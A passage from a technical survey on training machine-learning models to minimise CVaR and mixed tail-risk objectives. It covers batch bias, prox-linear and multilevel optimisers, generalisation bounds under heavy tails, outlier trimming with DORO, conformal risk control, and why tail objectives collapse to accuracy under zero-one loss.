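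Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, proposed a top-$k$ rule of this kind as a standalone training method. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking one gradient step per random batch. Ordered SGD computes every loss in the batch but uses only the gradients of the $k$ largest. Kawaguchi and Lu showed that it minimises a weighted sum of the ranked losses and derived the exact weight for each rank. These weights approach a form based on the Beta distribution as the dataset grows. Levy and colleagues note that the method is essentially their batch estimator for CVaR, although Kawaguchi and Lu did not connect it to CVaR.

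Any mixed CVaR computed on batches is a weighted sum of top-$k$ averages, so it also becomes another mixed CVaR of the full data, with its weight spread over a range of tail shares. The objective therefore depends on batch size. If eight devices each compute a CVaR on their own 64 examples and average the results, they minimise the objective for batches of 64, even though each step uses 512 examples. Targeting a mean tail share of 1% with the batch maximum requires a batch of 199 examples. Small batches may suit a designer who wants smoothly declining rank weights, but the designer should work out which weights they produce.

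### Joint steps on the model and its thresholds

One way to avoid the bias is to keep a single threshold $t$ for the whole of training and update it along with the model. Meng and Gower write out the method for one random example at a time. With step size $\eta$, parameters $w$ and a loss of $\ell$ on the example:

1. If $\ell\le t$, leave the model unchanged and lower $t$ by $\eta$.
2. If $\ell>t$, move $w$ against the gradient of the loss, multiplied by $\eta/\alpha$, and raise $t$ by $\eta(1/\alpha-1)$.

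At alpha = 0.1, each loss above the threshold raises it nine times as far as each loss below lowers it, so the threshold settles at the intended level, with one loss in ten above it. Because the threshold expression is an ordinary average, the steps are unbiased at any batch size.

Small batches make the gradient noisy. At alpha = 0.01, 53% of batches of 64 contain no tail example, and once the threshold is accurate, these batches produce no gradient. In the other batches, the gradient of each tail example is multiplied by 100. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, found that this method usually caused numerical overflow in neural networks at the learning rates used for average-loss training. They had to use much smaller rates, which slowed training.

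A mixed CVaR needs one threshold for each tail, each following the same rule with its own alpha. In the earlier mixture, the gradient multipliers are 0.5, 1.1 and 3.1, ten times the rank weights. Their mean square over the examples is 1.57, compared with 10 for the CVaR at 0.1 alone and 1 for the average loss. Including the average therefore removes most of the extra noise.

### The prox-linear method

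Meng and Gower attribute part of the problem to gradient descent's use of a linear approximation to the objective around the current point. This approximation can make the excess $\max(\ell-t,0)$ negative, even though the true excess is never negative. A step can therefore be far too long when a loss is only just above the threshold.

Their prox-linear method approximates only the loss inside the maximum and keeps the cut-off at zero. It then minimises this better approximation plus a penalty for moving far from the current point. The solution has a closed form and costs about as much as a gradient step. With gradient $g$, step size $\eta$ for the model and $\tau$ for the threshold, it uses the multiplier

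$$c=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha},\ \frac{\max(\ell-t+\tau,\,0)}{\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\tau}\right\},$$

then changes $w$ by $-\eta c g$ and $t$ by $-\tau+\tau c$.

Suppose alpha is 0.05, the loss is 1.0, the threshold is 0.9, the squared length of the gradient is 4 and both step sizes are 0.1. The joint gradient method uses the full multiplier of 20. Its step raises the threshold to 2.8, and a linear approximation predicts a loss of −7, which is impossible for most losses. The prox-linear method uses a multiplier of 0.4. The predicted loss and the threshold both fall to 0.84, which is exactly where the example leaves the tail.

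Meng and Gower use separate step sizes for the threshold and the model parameters because only the threshold has the units of the loss. Their version, SPL+, multiplies the threshold's step size by the initial average loss and divides the parameters' step size by it. This leaves one number to tune, with 1 as a natural default.

The experiments compared prox-linear methods with joint gradient steps at alpha = 0.05, on synthetic problems with ten parameters and on four public datasets. Step sizes on the synthetic problems ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$. With squared and logistic losses, the prox-linear methods worked over a much wider range of step sizes than gradient steps did, but with absolute loss the difference was barely noticeable. The default step size of 1 was close to the best setting on the two real regression datasets but not on the two classification datasets. After tuning, gradient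 steps often did about as well as the prox-linear methods, whose benefit is mainly that they need less tuning. Both methods have the same guaranteed rate, with an error bound that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps.

Meng and Gower leave the combination of average loss and CVaR to future work, but the extension is simple. For a mean-CVaR mix, one can take an ordinary gradient step for the average-loss part, then apply the truncated step to the loss predicted after that gradient step. With several thresholds, the update has no such short formula, but computing it still only requires finding one number, the multiplier of the gradient.

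### Batch and multilevel estimators

Levy and colleagues accept the bias of the batch objective and ask how large a batch has to be. Their simplest method draws a batch, finds the weights that give its CVaR, and takes a step along the weighted gradient. The variance of this gradient is at most of order $1/(\alpha b)$, where $\alpha b$ is the expected number of tail examples in a batch, so this number controls both the bias and the noise.

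They adapt a multilevel Monte Carlo method to get the low bias of a very large batch with much less computation on average. Each step works as follows.

1. Compute the CVaR gradient on a small batch of $b_0$ examples.
2. Choose a whole number $J$ at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2 and so on up to a limit, and extend the batch to $2^J b_0$ examples.
3. Compute the CVaR gradient on the extended batch, and subtract the mean of the CVaR gradients on its two halves.
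4. Divide this difference by the probability of the chosen $J$, and add it to the gradient from the first step.

The difference estimates how much the gradient changes when the batch size doubles. On average these changes add up, so the resulting estimate has the same expected value as the gradient on the largest possible batch. With $b_0=10$ and up to ten doublings, a step uses 110 examples on average but has the same bias as a batch of 10,240.

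For convex losses, this method finds parameters whose CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum using on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the model. Levy and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that learns from random examples can do better in the worst case. The proof uses two data distributions that differ only slightly in the probability of a rare event, which is near $\alpha$, so telling them apart takes many draws. The guarantee is of order $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ for joint gradient steps and $n/\varepsilon^2$ for full-dataset steps. At $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 60{,}000$ examples, the three guarantees are 10 thousand, 1 million and 6 million evaluations, ignoring constants.

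Both estimators extend to a mixed CVaR by computing each component on the same batch and summing the gradients, weighted by their mixture weights. The batch needs sorting only once for all components.

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, minimising CVaR and two chi-square objectives. One dataset combines the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST with 600 typed digits, and the other is ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes. On the digits, full-dataset training needed 9 to 16 times as many gradient evaluations as training with batches of 50 to 5,000 to get within 2% of the best objective value. On ImageNet, it needed 27 to 36 times as many. They report running times only for the chi-square objective that uses a penalty instead of a hard limit on the divergence.

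| Batch size | Digits, minutes | Digits, passes | ImageNet, minutes | ImageNet, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never reached | never reached | 850 | 7 |
| 50 | 24 | 107 | 116 | 5 |
| 500 | 5.8 | 104 | 29 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 | 131 | 16.5 | 5 |
| Full dataset | 37 | 1,680 | 380 | 180 |

The bias mattered less than the theory allows. Training with batches larger than 10 mostly ended close to the true minimum. The batch CVaRs were too low by about the predicted amount, but the parameters that minimised them were close to those that minimised the full objective. The multilevel method has a better guarantee, but it was much slower than plain batches because its gradients were noisier. For problems like these, a plain batch of a few hundred examples is the better choice.

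On new digits, the robust objectives reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with training on the average loss, and average performance hardly worsened. The gains in accuracy were minor. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and their accuracy rose by about four points, while the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about one point.

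### Sampling as a game

Curi and colleagues change which examples enter the batch, so that training does not waste most of its draws on examples outside the tail. Their method, AdaCVaR, extends Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's game between a sampler and a learner. The sampler starts from equal weights and, as in the original game, raises the weights of examples with high losses, while the learner takes ordinary gradient steps on the sampled examples. AdaCVaR adds a cap on the sampling probabilities, which changes the objective from the maximal loss to CVaR.

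Let $k$ be $\alpha n$ rounded down. The sampler's weights define a distribution over sets of $k$ examples, where each set's probability is proportional to the product of its members' weights. This is a simple case of a determinantal point process. If we draw a set from this distribution and then pick one of its members uniformly, no example has a probability above $1/k$, however large its weight. Curi and colleagues compute these probabilities approximately, without listing the sets. With $k=n$ the method is ordinary SGD, and with $k=1$ it reduces to a game for the maximal loss.

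For losses between 0 and 1, the expected CVaR of the result after $T$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{n\log n/T}$, plus the learner's own optimisation error. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the dataset size $n$. Levy and colleagues point out that this worst-case guarantee is roughly no better than that of full-dataset training, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

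With linear models at alpha = 0.01, AdaCVaR matched or beat the other methods on CVaR in regression. In classification, joint gradient steps reached a lower CVaR of the surrogate loss than AdaCVaR, but accuracy was poor because the model gave the classes nearly equal probabilities. Similarly uncertain predictions appeared earlier with noisy labels and small tails. AdaCVaR was about as accurate as average-loss training and had a much lower CVaR. The comparison raises a question about the objective as well as the optimiser, because a method that minimises CVaR less completely can produce a more useful classifier.

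The pattern was similar for neural networks on three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. AdaCVaR equalled the accuracy of average-loss training on all three and had a lower CVaR. On CIFAR-10, joint gradient steps again had a lower CVaR than AdaCVaR but nearly uniform predictions. Curi and colleagues also report how many passes over the data each method needed to reach 85% training accuracy:

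| Method | Passes to 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdaCVaR | 7 |
| Average loss | 9 |
| Smoothed threshold formula | 21 |
| Joint gradient steps | never above 70% |

Curi and colleagues then changed the class frequencies between training and test data. In binary problems they reduced the majority class to 10% of the training data, and on CIFAR-10 they gave the training classes very unequal sizes. With alpha = 0.1, AdaCVaR had the highest test accuracy in both settings. On CIFAR-10 its lead over average-loss training was large for VGG16 and small for ResNet-18. They suggest that ResNet-18 fitted the training data almost perfectly, which leaves little difference between the average loss and the tail loss.

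The game extends to a mixed CVaR by using a separate sampler for each tail share. At each step, the algorithm picks a component with probability equal to its mixture weight, then draws an example from that component's sampler. If the component is the average loss, it draws the example uniformly. An example's overall probability of being drawn is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the components.

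### Optimisers for spectral risks

Keeping a separate threshold or sampler for each tail share becomes cumbersome when there are many, so several optimisers work directly with the rank weights. They use the fact that a mixed CVaR is the largest weighted sum of the losses over all reorderings of its rank weights and all averages of those reorderings. This set of weights replaces the set of capped weights used for a single CVaR. The methods differ in how they keep the weights up to date without computing every loss at every step.

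Mehta and colleagues introduced LSVRG in 2022. It computes and sorts all the losses at the start of each pass, then keeps the example weights fixed while taking steps on single examples. To reduce noise, it compares each example's gradient with its gradient at the start of the pass. On four regression datasets, LSVRG converged quickly for the average, the extremile and a spectrum with exponentially declining weights, often much faster than SGD with batches of 64. For CVaR at a tail share of 0.5, it was no faster than SGD. The method relies on the ranking of losses stabilizing during training, and under CVaR the ranking was still changing after 64 passes.

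The same paper compares the resulting models on 20,000 wildlife photographs from the iWildCam dataset, using a linear classifier on pretrained features. CVaR training reduced the test losses beyond about the 95th percentile. The two smoother spectra generally did better than CVaR on the rest of the distribution, and generally better than average-loss training throughout. This is direct evidence for spreading the weight over several tail shares, but it comes from only one dataset.

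Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, replaced the periodic full pass with a table of every example's most recently computed loss. Their optimiser, Prospect, updates one entry per step and calculates the weights from the table. Old entries are slightly wrong, but the errors and the bias they cause vanish as the model converges. A second table of past gradients reduces the noise. Prospect has only a learning rate to tune, and it could converge two to three times as fast as SGD and other baselines on tabular, image and text benchmarks. Storing a gradient for every example is feasible for a linear model but would take an enormous amount of memory for a large neural network.

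The fast rates proved for LSVRG and Prospect apply to an objective smoothed by the small penalty for uneven weights described earlier. Without that penalty, training can oscillate around points where losses are tied. *SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) instead penalises changes in the weights from one round to the next. Each round computes all the losses, moves the weights part of the way towards the worst case, and then makes one pass of gradient steps with the weights fixed. This penalty matters less in later rounds, so the method converges to the minimum of the original objective. For convex, smooth losses with a suitable penalty on the parameters, the expected squared distance to the best parameters falls with the inverse square of the number of rounds.

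Ge and Jiang compared the optimisers on five regression datasets with CVaR, the extremile and the exponential spectrum. SGD with batches of 64 stalled short of the minimum because of its bias. LSVRG and Prospect, run without smoothing, often stopped short too. SOREL reached the minimum in every setting and was the fastest in most. On a dataset of power-plant output, Prospect needed fewer examples than SOREL but much more time, because it recalculates all the weights at every step. All the models were linear, and Ge and Jiang leave convergence for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, to future work.

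## Sampling error, heavy tails and mislabelled examples

An optimiser can find the exact minimum of a mixed CVaR, but only for the training examples. As the objective concentrates on the tail, the result depends on fewer examples, so it matters more which examples happened to enter the dataset and whether their labels are right.

### The effective number of examples

Suppose the losses vary independently with the same variance $\sigma^2$. A weighted sum of them with rank weights $r_k$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum_k r_k^2$, while the plain average of $N$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The two are equal when $N$ is the effective number of examples,

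$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k r_k^2}.$$

The table gives this number for the ten losses. The mixture again puts weight 0.5 on the average loss, 0.3 on the CVaR at alpha = 0.5 and 0.2 on the CVaR at alpha = 0.1.

| Objective | Effective number | Weight on the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 0.10 |
| Three-part mixture | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Maximal loss | 1 | 1.00 |

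For a single CVaR, the effective number is $\alpha n$ if that is whole. For a mean-CVaR mix with weight $s$ on the CVaR, it is

$$\frac{n}{1+s^2(1/\alpha-1)}.$$

Halving the weight on a small tail roughly quadruples the effective number of examples. With 60,000 examples and alpha = 0.01, the effective number is 600 for CVaR alone, about 2,300 for an equal mix with the average loss ($s=0.5$), and about 12,000 at $s=0.2$.

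This measure is only a rough guide, because the weights depend on the losses and tail losses usually vary more than typical ones. With 10,000 exponentially distributed losses of mean 1, the average loss has a standard error of 0.01. At alpha = 0.01, an effective number of 100 would give a standard error of 0.10 for CVaR, but the true figure is about 0.14. About half of the variance comes from differences among the tail losses, and the rest from random variation in how many examples exceed the true threshold.

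### A bound for bounded losses

A generalisation bound limits the gap between an objective's value on the training examples and its value on the distribution they came from. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, prove one for a family of objectives that includes CVaR. They assume independent examples and losses between 0 and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

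$$\left|\text{true CVaR}-\text{training CVaR}\right|\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[2R_n+\frac{B\left(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\right)}{\sqrt n}\right].$$

$R_n$ is the expected Rademacher average, which measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can correlate with random signs attached to the examples. For standard classes it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The true CVaR of the model with the lowest training CVaR exceeds the lowest true CVaR in the class by at most twice the bound.

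The factor $1/\alpha$ comes from the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold $t$, CVaR training averages the transformed loss $t+\max(\ell-t,0)/\alpha$, which changes at most $1/\alpha$ times as fast as the loss. If the training average of this transformed loss is close to its true mean for every model and every $t$, their minima over $t$ are close too.

With $B=1$, 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the second term in the bracket is 0.016. Dividing by the tail share $\alpha$ gives 0.16 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.6 at $\alpha=0.01$. A bound of 1.6 is useless because the losses cannot exceed 1. The bound is pessimistic for small tails. With one fixed model and a known threshold, at most a share $\alpha$ of the losses exceeds the threshold, so the standard deviation of the estimate is at most $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, or 0.04 at $\alpha=0.01$. The guarantee for multilevel batch training described earlier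 also depends on $\alpha$ in this milder way.

*Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) bounds the sampling and optimisation errors together. It analyses one pass of joint gradient steps on the model and its threshold, for convex losses between 0 and 1. If the gradients have length at most 1 and the permitted parameters lie within a distance of 1 of each other, the bound guarantees an expected excess of at most 0.1 after 200 examples for the average loss, and after 36,200 for conditional value-at-risk at alpha = 0.1.

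As with batch bias, a bound for a mixed CVaR follows component by component, so the factor $1/\alpha$ becomes $\sum_j\lambda_j/\alpha_j$. To make all $m$ bounds hold at once, one replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/m$. For the three-part mixture the factor is

$$\frac{0.5}{1}+\frac{0.3}{0.5}+\frac{0.2}{0.1}=3.1,$$

compared with 10 for the CVaR at 0.1 alone. On the ten losses this is also $n$ times the largest rank weight, $10\times0.31$. The weight on the single worst example therefore controls this bound.

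### Heavy-tailed losses

Squared error and cross-entropy have no upper limit, so the bounds above do not cover them without further assumptions. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* assumes only that the mean of $\ell^p$ is at most $A$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2. When $p$ is below 2, the losses may have infinite variance. The paper bounds the excess CVaR of the trained model by

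$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,A^{1/p}\left(\frac{d\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1-1/p},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the model class, much as the VC dimension does, and $C$ depends only on $p$. At $p=2$, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, apart from the logarithm, and halving it takes four times as much data. At $p=1.5$ it takes eight times as much, and at $p=1.2$ it takes 64 times as much.

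A matching lower bound shows that no learning method can achieve a better exponent. To see why, suppose the loss is $(An)^{1/p}$ with probability $1/n$ and zero otherwise. This distribution satisfies the assumption and has a CVaR of $A^{1/p}n^{-(1-1/p)}/\alpha$. But about 37% of samples of size $n$ contain no large loss, so they look the same as samples from a distribution that is always zero.

The bound's mild dependence on $\delta$ is too optimistic for plain CVaR. Suppose a loss equals 1,000 with probability one in a million and is otherwise zero, so that $p=2$ and $A=1$. At alpha = 0.1 the true CVaR is 0.01. About one in every thousand samples of size 1,000 contains the large loss, which raises the sample's CVaR to at least 10. Under the paper's bound for a single model, the sample CVaR should exceed the true value by more than 1.76 with probability at most 0.0009. Capping each loss at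 $(An)^{1/p}$, which the paper also proposes, solves the problem. The cap here is 31.6, and a sample with one large loss then has a CVaR of 0.32.

The paper also separates the error caused by estimating the threshold. If the losses have a positive density around the true threshold, this error shrinks roughly like $1/n$ and soon becomes negligible. If very few losses lie near the threshold, the error can shrink almost as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$, and a tiny change in the data can move the estimated threshold a long way.

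For data that include corrupted examples, the paper proposes a truncated median-of-means estimator. For each candidate model and threshold, it works as follows.

1. Split the examples at random into blocks.
2. Compute $t+\max(\ell-t,0)/\alpha$ for each example, and replace any value above a cap with the cap.
3. Average the capped values within each block.
4. Take the median of the block averages.

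Training then chooses the model and threshold with the smallest median. The cap limits how much one example can change its block, and the median limits the effect of a minority of badly affected blocks. If the blocks are small, the median can also miss a genuine tail. When the ten losses are split into five blocks of two, at most two blocks contain a loss above 0.8. The median at $t=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.2$ is therefore 0.8, so the estimated CVaR is at most 0.8 instead of 3.7. Each block has to be large enough to contain several tail examples.

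If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is corrupted, the guarantee has an extra term of order $A^{1/p}\varepsilon^{1-1/p}/\alpha$, which more data cannot reduce. Suppose 1% of the losses change from 0 to 10 while the rest stay at 0. The mean square of all the losses is then only 1, but the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ rises from 0 to 1. No method can distinguish corruption from a real hazard in that 1% using the losses alone.

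The estimator is impractical for models with many parameters because it searches a grid of candidates. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (Holland and Haress, 2020) had already proposed a more practical procedure for losses with finite variance. It runs several gradient-descent processes in parallel and uses a robust estimate of CVaR to choose among the resulting models. The estimate uses half of the validation data to set the threshold and the other half to compute a robust mean of the losses beyond it, for example by median-of-means.

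The 2026 paper also constructs two models, one with a strictly lower true CVaR, whose ranking on the training data can change when a single example is added or removed. The probability of drawing such a dataset is at least of order $n^{1-p}$, ignoring logarithms. The average loss has a similar weakness, although the paper presents this as a weakness of CVaR in contrast to the average. With tails this heavy, a single loss of order $n$ also occurs with probability of order $n^{1-p}$, and it moves the average by a fixed amount. It can move CVaR by up to $1/\alpha$ times as much.

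### Wrong labels and DORO

If the example with a loss of 6.0 among the ten is mislabelled, it has a weight of 0.1 in the average loss, 0.31 in the mixture, 0.5 in the CVaR at 0.2 and 1 in the maximal loss. Mislabelled examples tend to enter the tail first, which is why the calibration theorem described earlier limits how small the tail can be. If 5% of examples are mislabelled and have the highest losses, they receive half the weight in the CVaR at alpha = 0.1, but only 15.5% in the three-part mixture.

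In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how far outliers explain the poor results of tail-focused training. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples and a small neural network. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, CVaR and chi-square DRO were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both much worse again but barely affected average-loss training. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal, which may also have discarded hard but correctly labelled examples.

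Their remedy, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, drops a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with the highest losses before taking the tail. At each step the method sorts the losses in a batch, sets aside the largest ones, and computes the CVaR gradient on the rest. On the ten losses with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it drops the 6.0. Nine examples remain, so a tail share of 0.2 covers 1.8 of them, and the objective is

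$$\frac{1.4+0.8\times0.8}{1.8}=1.13.$$

The rank weights are 0, 0.56 and 0.44, followed by zeros. They rise after the first rank, so the objective is not a mixed CVaR and can be non-convex even when each loss is convex. The number of dropped examples is rounded down, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ none are dropped from a batch of fewer than 100.

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and there are 162,770 training photographs. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and there are 269,038 comments. Zhai and colleagues defined four groups in COMPAS and 16 in each of the other datasets. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for the group with the lowest accuracy.

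| Training objective | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but some of the gains are uncertain. On CivilComments, for example, the 95% intervals for CVaR with and without DORO overlap. On CelebA, dropping 1% of the examples cut the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy between passes from 11.5 points to 4.0, still well above the 0.7 points with average-loss training. CVaR's average accuracy there was also much lower, at 82.8% compared with 95.0% for average-loss training. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model, and none of the label-free selection rules they tried was satisfactory.

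### What trimming can discard

The main objection to DORO is that it may drop the rare cases that tail training is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues dropped between 0.5% and 1% in their main comparisons. If a model gives most of that group very high losses, DORO could drop nearly all of it. Those examples would then contribute nothing to the gradient and could return to training only if the model improved on them by learning from other examples.

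DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when it dropped more examples. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. At this value of $\varepsilon$, removing bad examples evidently helped more than losing any useful ones hurt, but finding the value required group labels.

Their theory gives little reassurance for groups this small. If the squared loss has a mean of at most $\sigma^2$ and the smallest group has share $\alpha$, they prove that the average loss of the worst group on clean data is at most the larger of

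$$3\times\text{DORO objective}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

With a group share of 0.008 and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the second quantity is about $27\sigma$. But the assumption on the squared loss already limits the average loss of any group that size to $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, or about $11\sigma$. The theorem adds information only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly a ninth of the group's share, which here means dropping fewer than one example in a thousand.

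A second theorem bounds the excess CVaR of the best DORO model on clean data. If the second moment is bounded, the excess is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and no method can improve on that rate. The contamination term in the median-of-means guarantee has the same exponent at $p=2$.

A designer could reduce the danger by trimming only the tail component of a mean-CVaR mix. Every example, even a trimmed one, would then keep its weight of $(1-s)/n$ from the average loss. With $s=0.5$, the loss of 6.0 would have a weight of 0.05, so the model could still learn from it slowly if its label is right.

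### Later methods for contaminated data

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of its objective, while its algorithm has no proven error bound or running time. They use a different kind of DRO, which allows inputs to shift by a limited average distance instead of reweighting the examples. For linear models with convex losses of limited slope, this is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. Their algorithm replaces the ordinary averages of inputs in its updates with robust ones. Its error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ even when an adversary inspects the data and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it. This guarantee is stronger than DORO's, but it covers small shifts in the inputs and does not protect subpopulations,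 which CVaR does.

*Interval CVaR*, which Liu and Pang proposed in 2022, averages the losses between two quantiles. DORO's CVaR version has the same form and, in the example above, averages the losses between the 72nd and 90th percentiles. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) analyses regression with interval CVaR under two kinds of distortion, one in the distribution before sampling and one in the sample itself.

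*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends trimming to losses that depend on several examples at once. Survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death, often use a loss that compares each patient with all those still at risk, so one cannot simply sort individual losses. The method uses two sets of weights. The first moves weight away from suspected outliers, capping each example's weight at $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$. The second concentrates on the hardest share $\alpha$ of what remains. Gradient steps on both sets of weights alternate with updates to the model. For ordinary losses, the objective reduces to dropping a share $\varepsilon$ and taking the CVaR of the rest, as in DORO. On two medical benchmarks, the method substantially improved worst-group performance. The paper's proposition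 shows that the update direction for the first set of weights is valid under regularity conditions, but it does not bound the error on clean data.

### Conformal control of tail risk

A low training CVaR doesn't guarantee a low CVaR on new examples. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) obtain such a guarantee by adjusting a single setting $c$ of the finished system on held-out data. In their tumour-detection example, $c$ is the probability above which the system marks a pixel as tumour, and the loss is the share of tumour pixels it misses. Raising $c$ never reduces that loss.

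Suppose there are $N$ calibration examples, the loss never exceeds $B$, and the designer wants a CVaR of at most $L$. With a threshold $t$ chosen on other data, let

$$g(x)=t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(x-t,0).$$

The method picks the largest $c$ for which

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(\ell_i(c))+g(B)\right]\le L.$$

The term $g(B)$ represents the worst possible loss on the next example. If the calibration examples and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the expected value of $g$ on the next example is at most $L$. The threshold expression is never below CVaR, so the CVaR of the loss on the next example is also at most $L$. This guarantee holds for any sample size and distribution, provided the losses are bounded and monotone in $c$ and the most cautious setting meets the limit. It averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can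 still lead to a setting that exceeds the limit.

How much of the limit the term for the unseen example uses up depends on the tail share. With $B=1$, $t=0$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the term is 20, which uses up 0.02 of the limit when $N=999$ and 0.2 when $N=99$. The method extends to a mixed CVaR by replacing $g$ with a weighted sum of such functions, one per component, each with its own fixed threshold.

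Adjusting only the final setting can badly hurt performance in other ways, for example by marking too much healthy tissue as tumour. Yeh and colleagues therefore include the adjustment in training. They split each batch in two, compute $c$ from one part, and take a gradient step on the performance of the other part, accounting for how $c$ changes with the model. Under the same risk limits, this gave better average performance than adjusting $c$ only after training, both in segmenting tumours and in operating a storage battery. The final guarantee still needs calibration examples not used in training.

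Conformal control does not correct wrong labels. If the calibration set contains wrong labels, the guarantee applies to losses measured against equally unreliable labels. Because the guarantee covers the population as a whole, it also doesn't limit the CVaR within any particular group.

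## When training on the tail changes nothing

Even with clean labels and plenty of data, training on the tail can select the same model as training on the average loss. This happens with the zero-one loss, because the average loss and the CVaR then both depend only on the number of errors. It can also happen with surrogate losses if the model is flexible enough to fit every training example, since its average loss, CVaR and maximal loss are then all zero.

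### The zero-one loss

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $R$ of $n$ examples. By the weight-cap form, its CVaR is the largest total weight that its errors can receive when no example gets more than $1/(\alpha n)$. There are $Rn$ errors, so the total is $R/\alpha$, unless that exceeds the total available weight of one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left\{1,\frac{R}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

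A classifier with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR, so minimising the error rate also minimises CVaR. If some available classifier has an error rate below alpha, the two objectives have the same minimisers. If none does, every available classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't be used to rank them.

This result comes from *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021). A similar result for DRO appeared earlier in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018). The earlier result covers f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences. For example, the objective for chi-square DRO with radius $\rho$ is $R+\sqrt{2\rho R(1-R)}$ until it reaches 1.

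Mixing tail shares does not help. A mixed CVaR of zero-one losses is

$$\sum_j\lambda_j\min\left\{1,\frac{R}{\alpha_j}\right\},$$

which also never falls as $R$ rises. The table includes the three-part mixture used earlier.

| Error rate | CVaR, alpha = 0.1 | CVaR, alpha = 0.5 | Three-part mixture | Chi-square DRO, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
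| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Every column ranks classifiers by their error rate, apart from ties at 1. A mixture that includes the average loss has no such ties, so the same classifiers always minimise both it and the error rate.

The reason is that the worst tenth of the data is whichever examples the classifier gets wrong. A classifier with ten errors in 100 has a CVaR of 1 at alpha = 0.1, whether the errors fall on one small group or are spread over the population. Hu and colleagues point out that the result also affects model selection, because choosing a penalty strength by the worst-case zero-one loss on validation data is the same as choosing it by accuracy, as long as the worst-case loss is below 1.

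Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, extends the result to quantiles, the tilted loss and several other families of objectives.

### What surrogate losses change

Cross-entropy takes many values, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have different CVaRs. Minimising the CVaR of a surrogate loss can therefore select a different model, but not necessarily a better one. Holland gives an example with two linear classifiers that always make opposite predictions. With suitable constants, the first is right on 90% of the data and confidently wrong on a single unusual input that makes up the other 10%.

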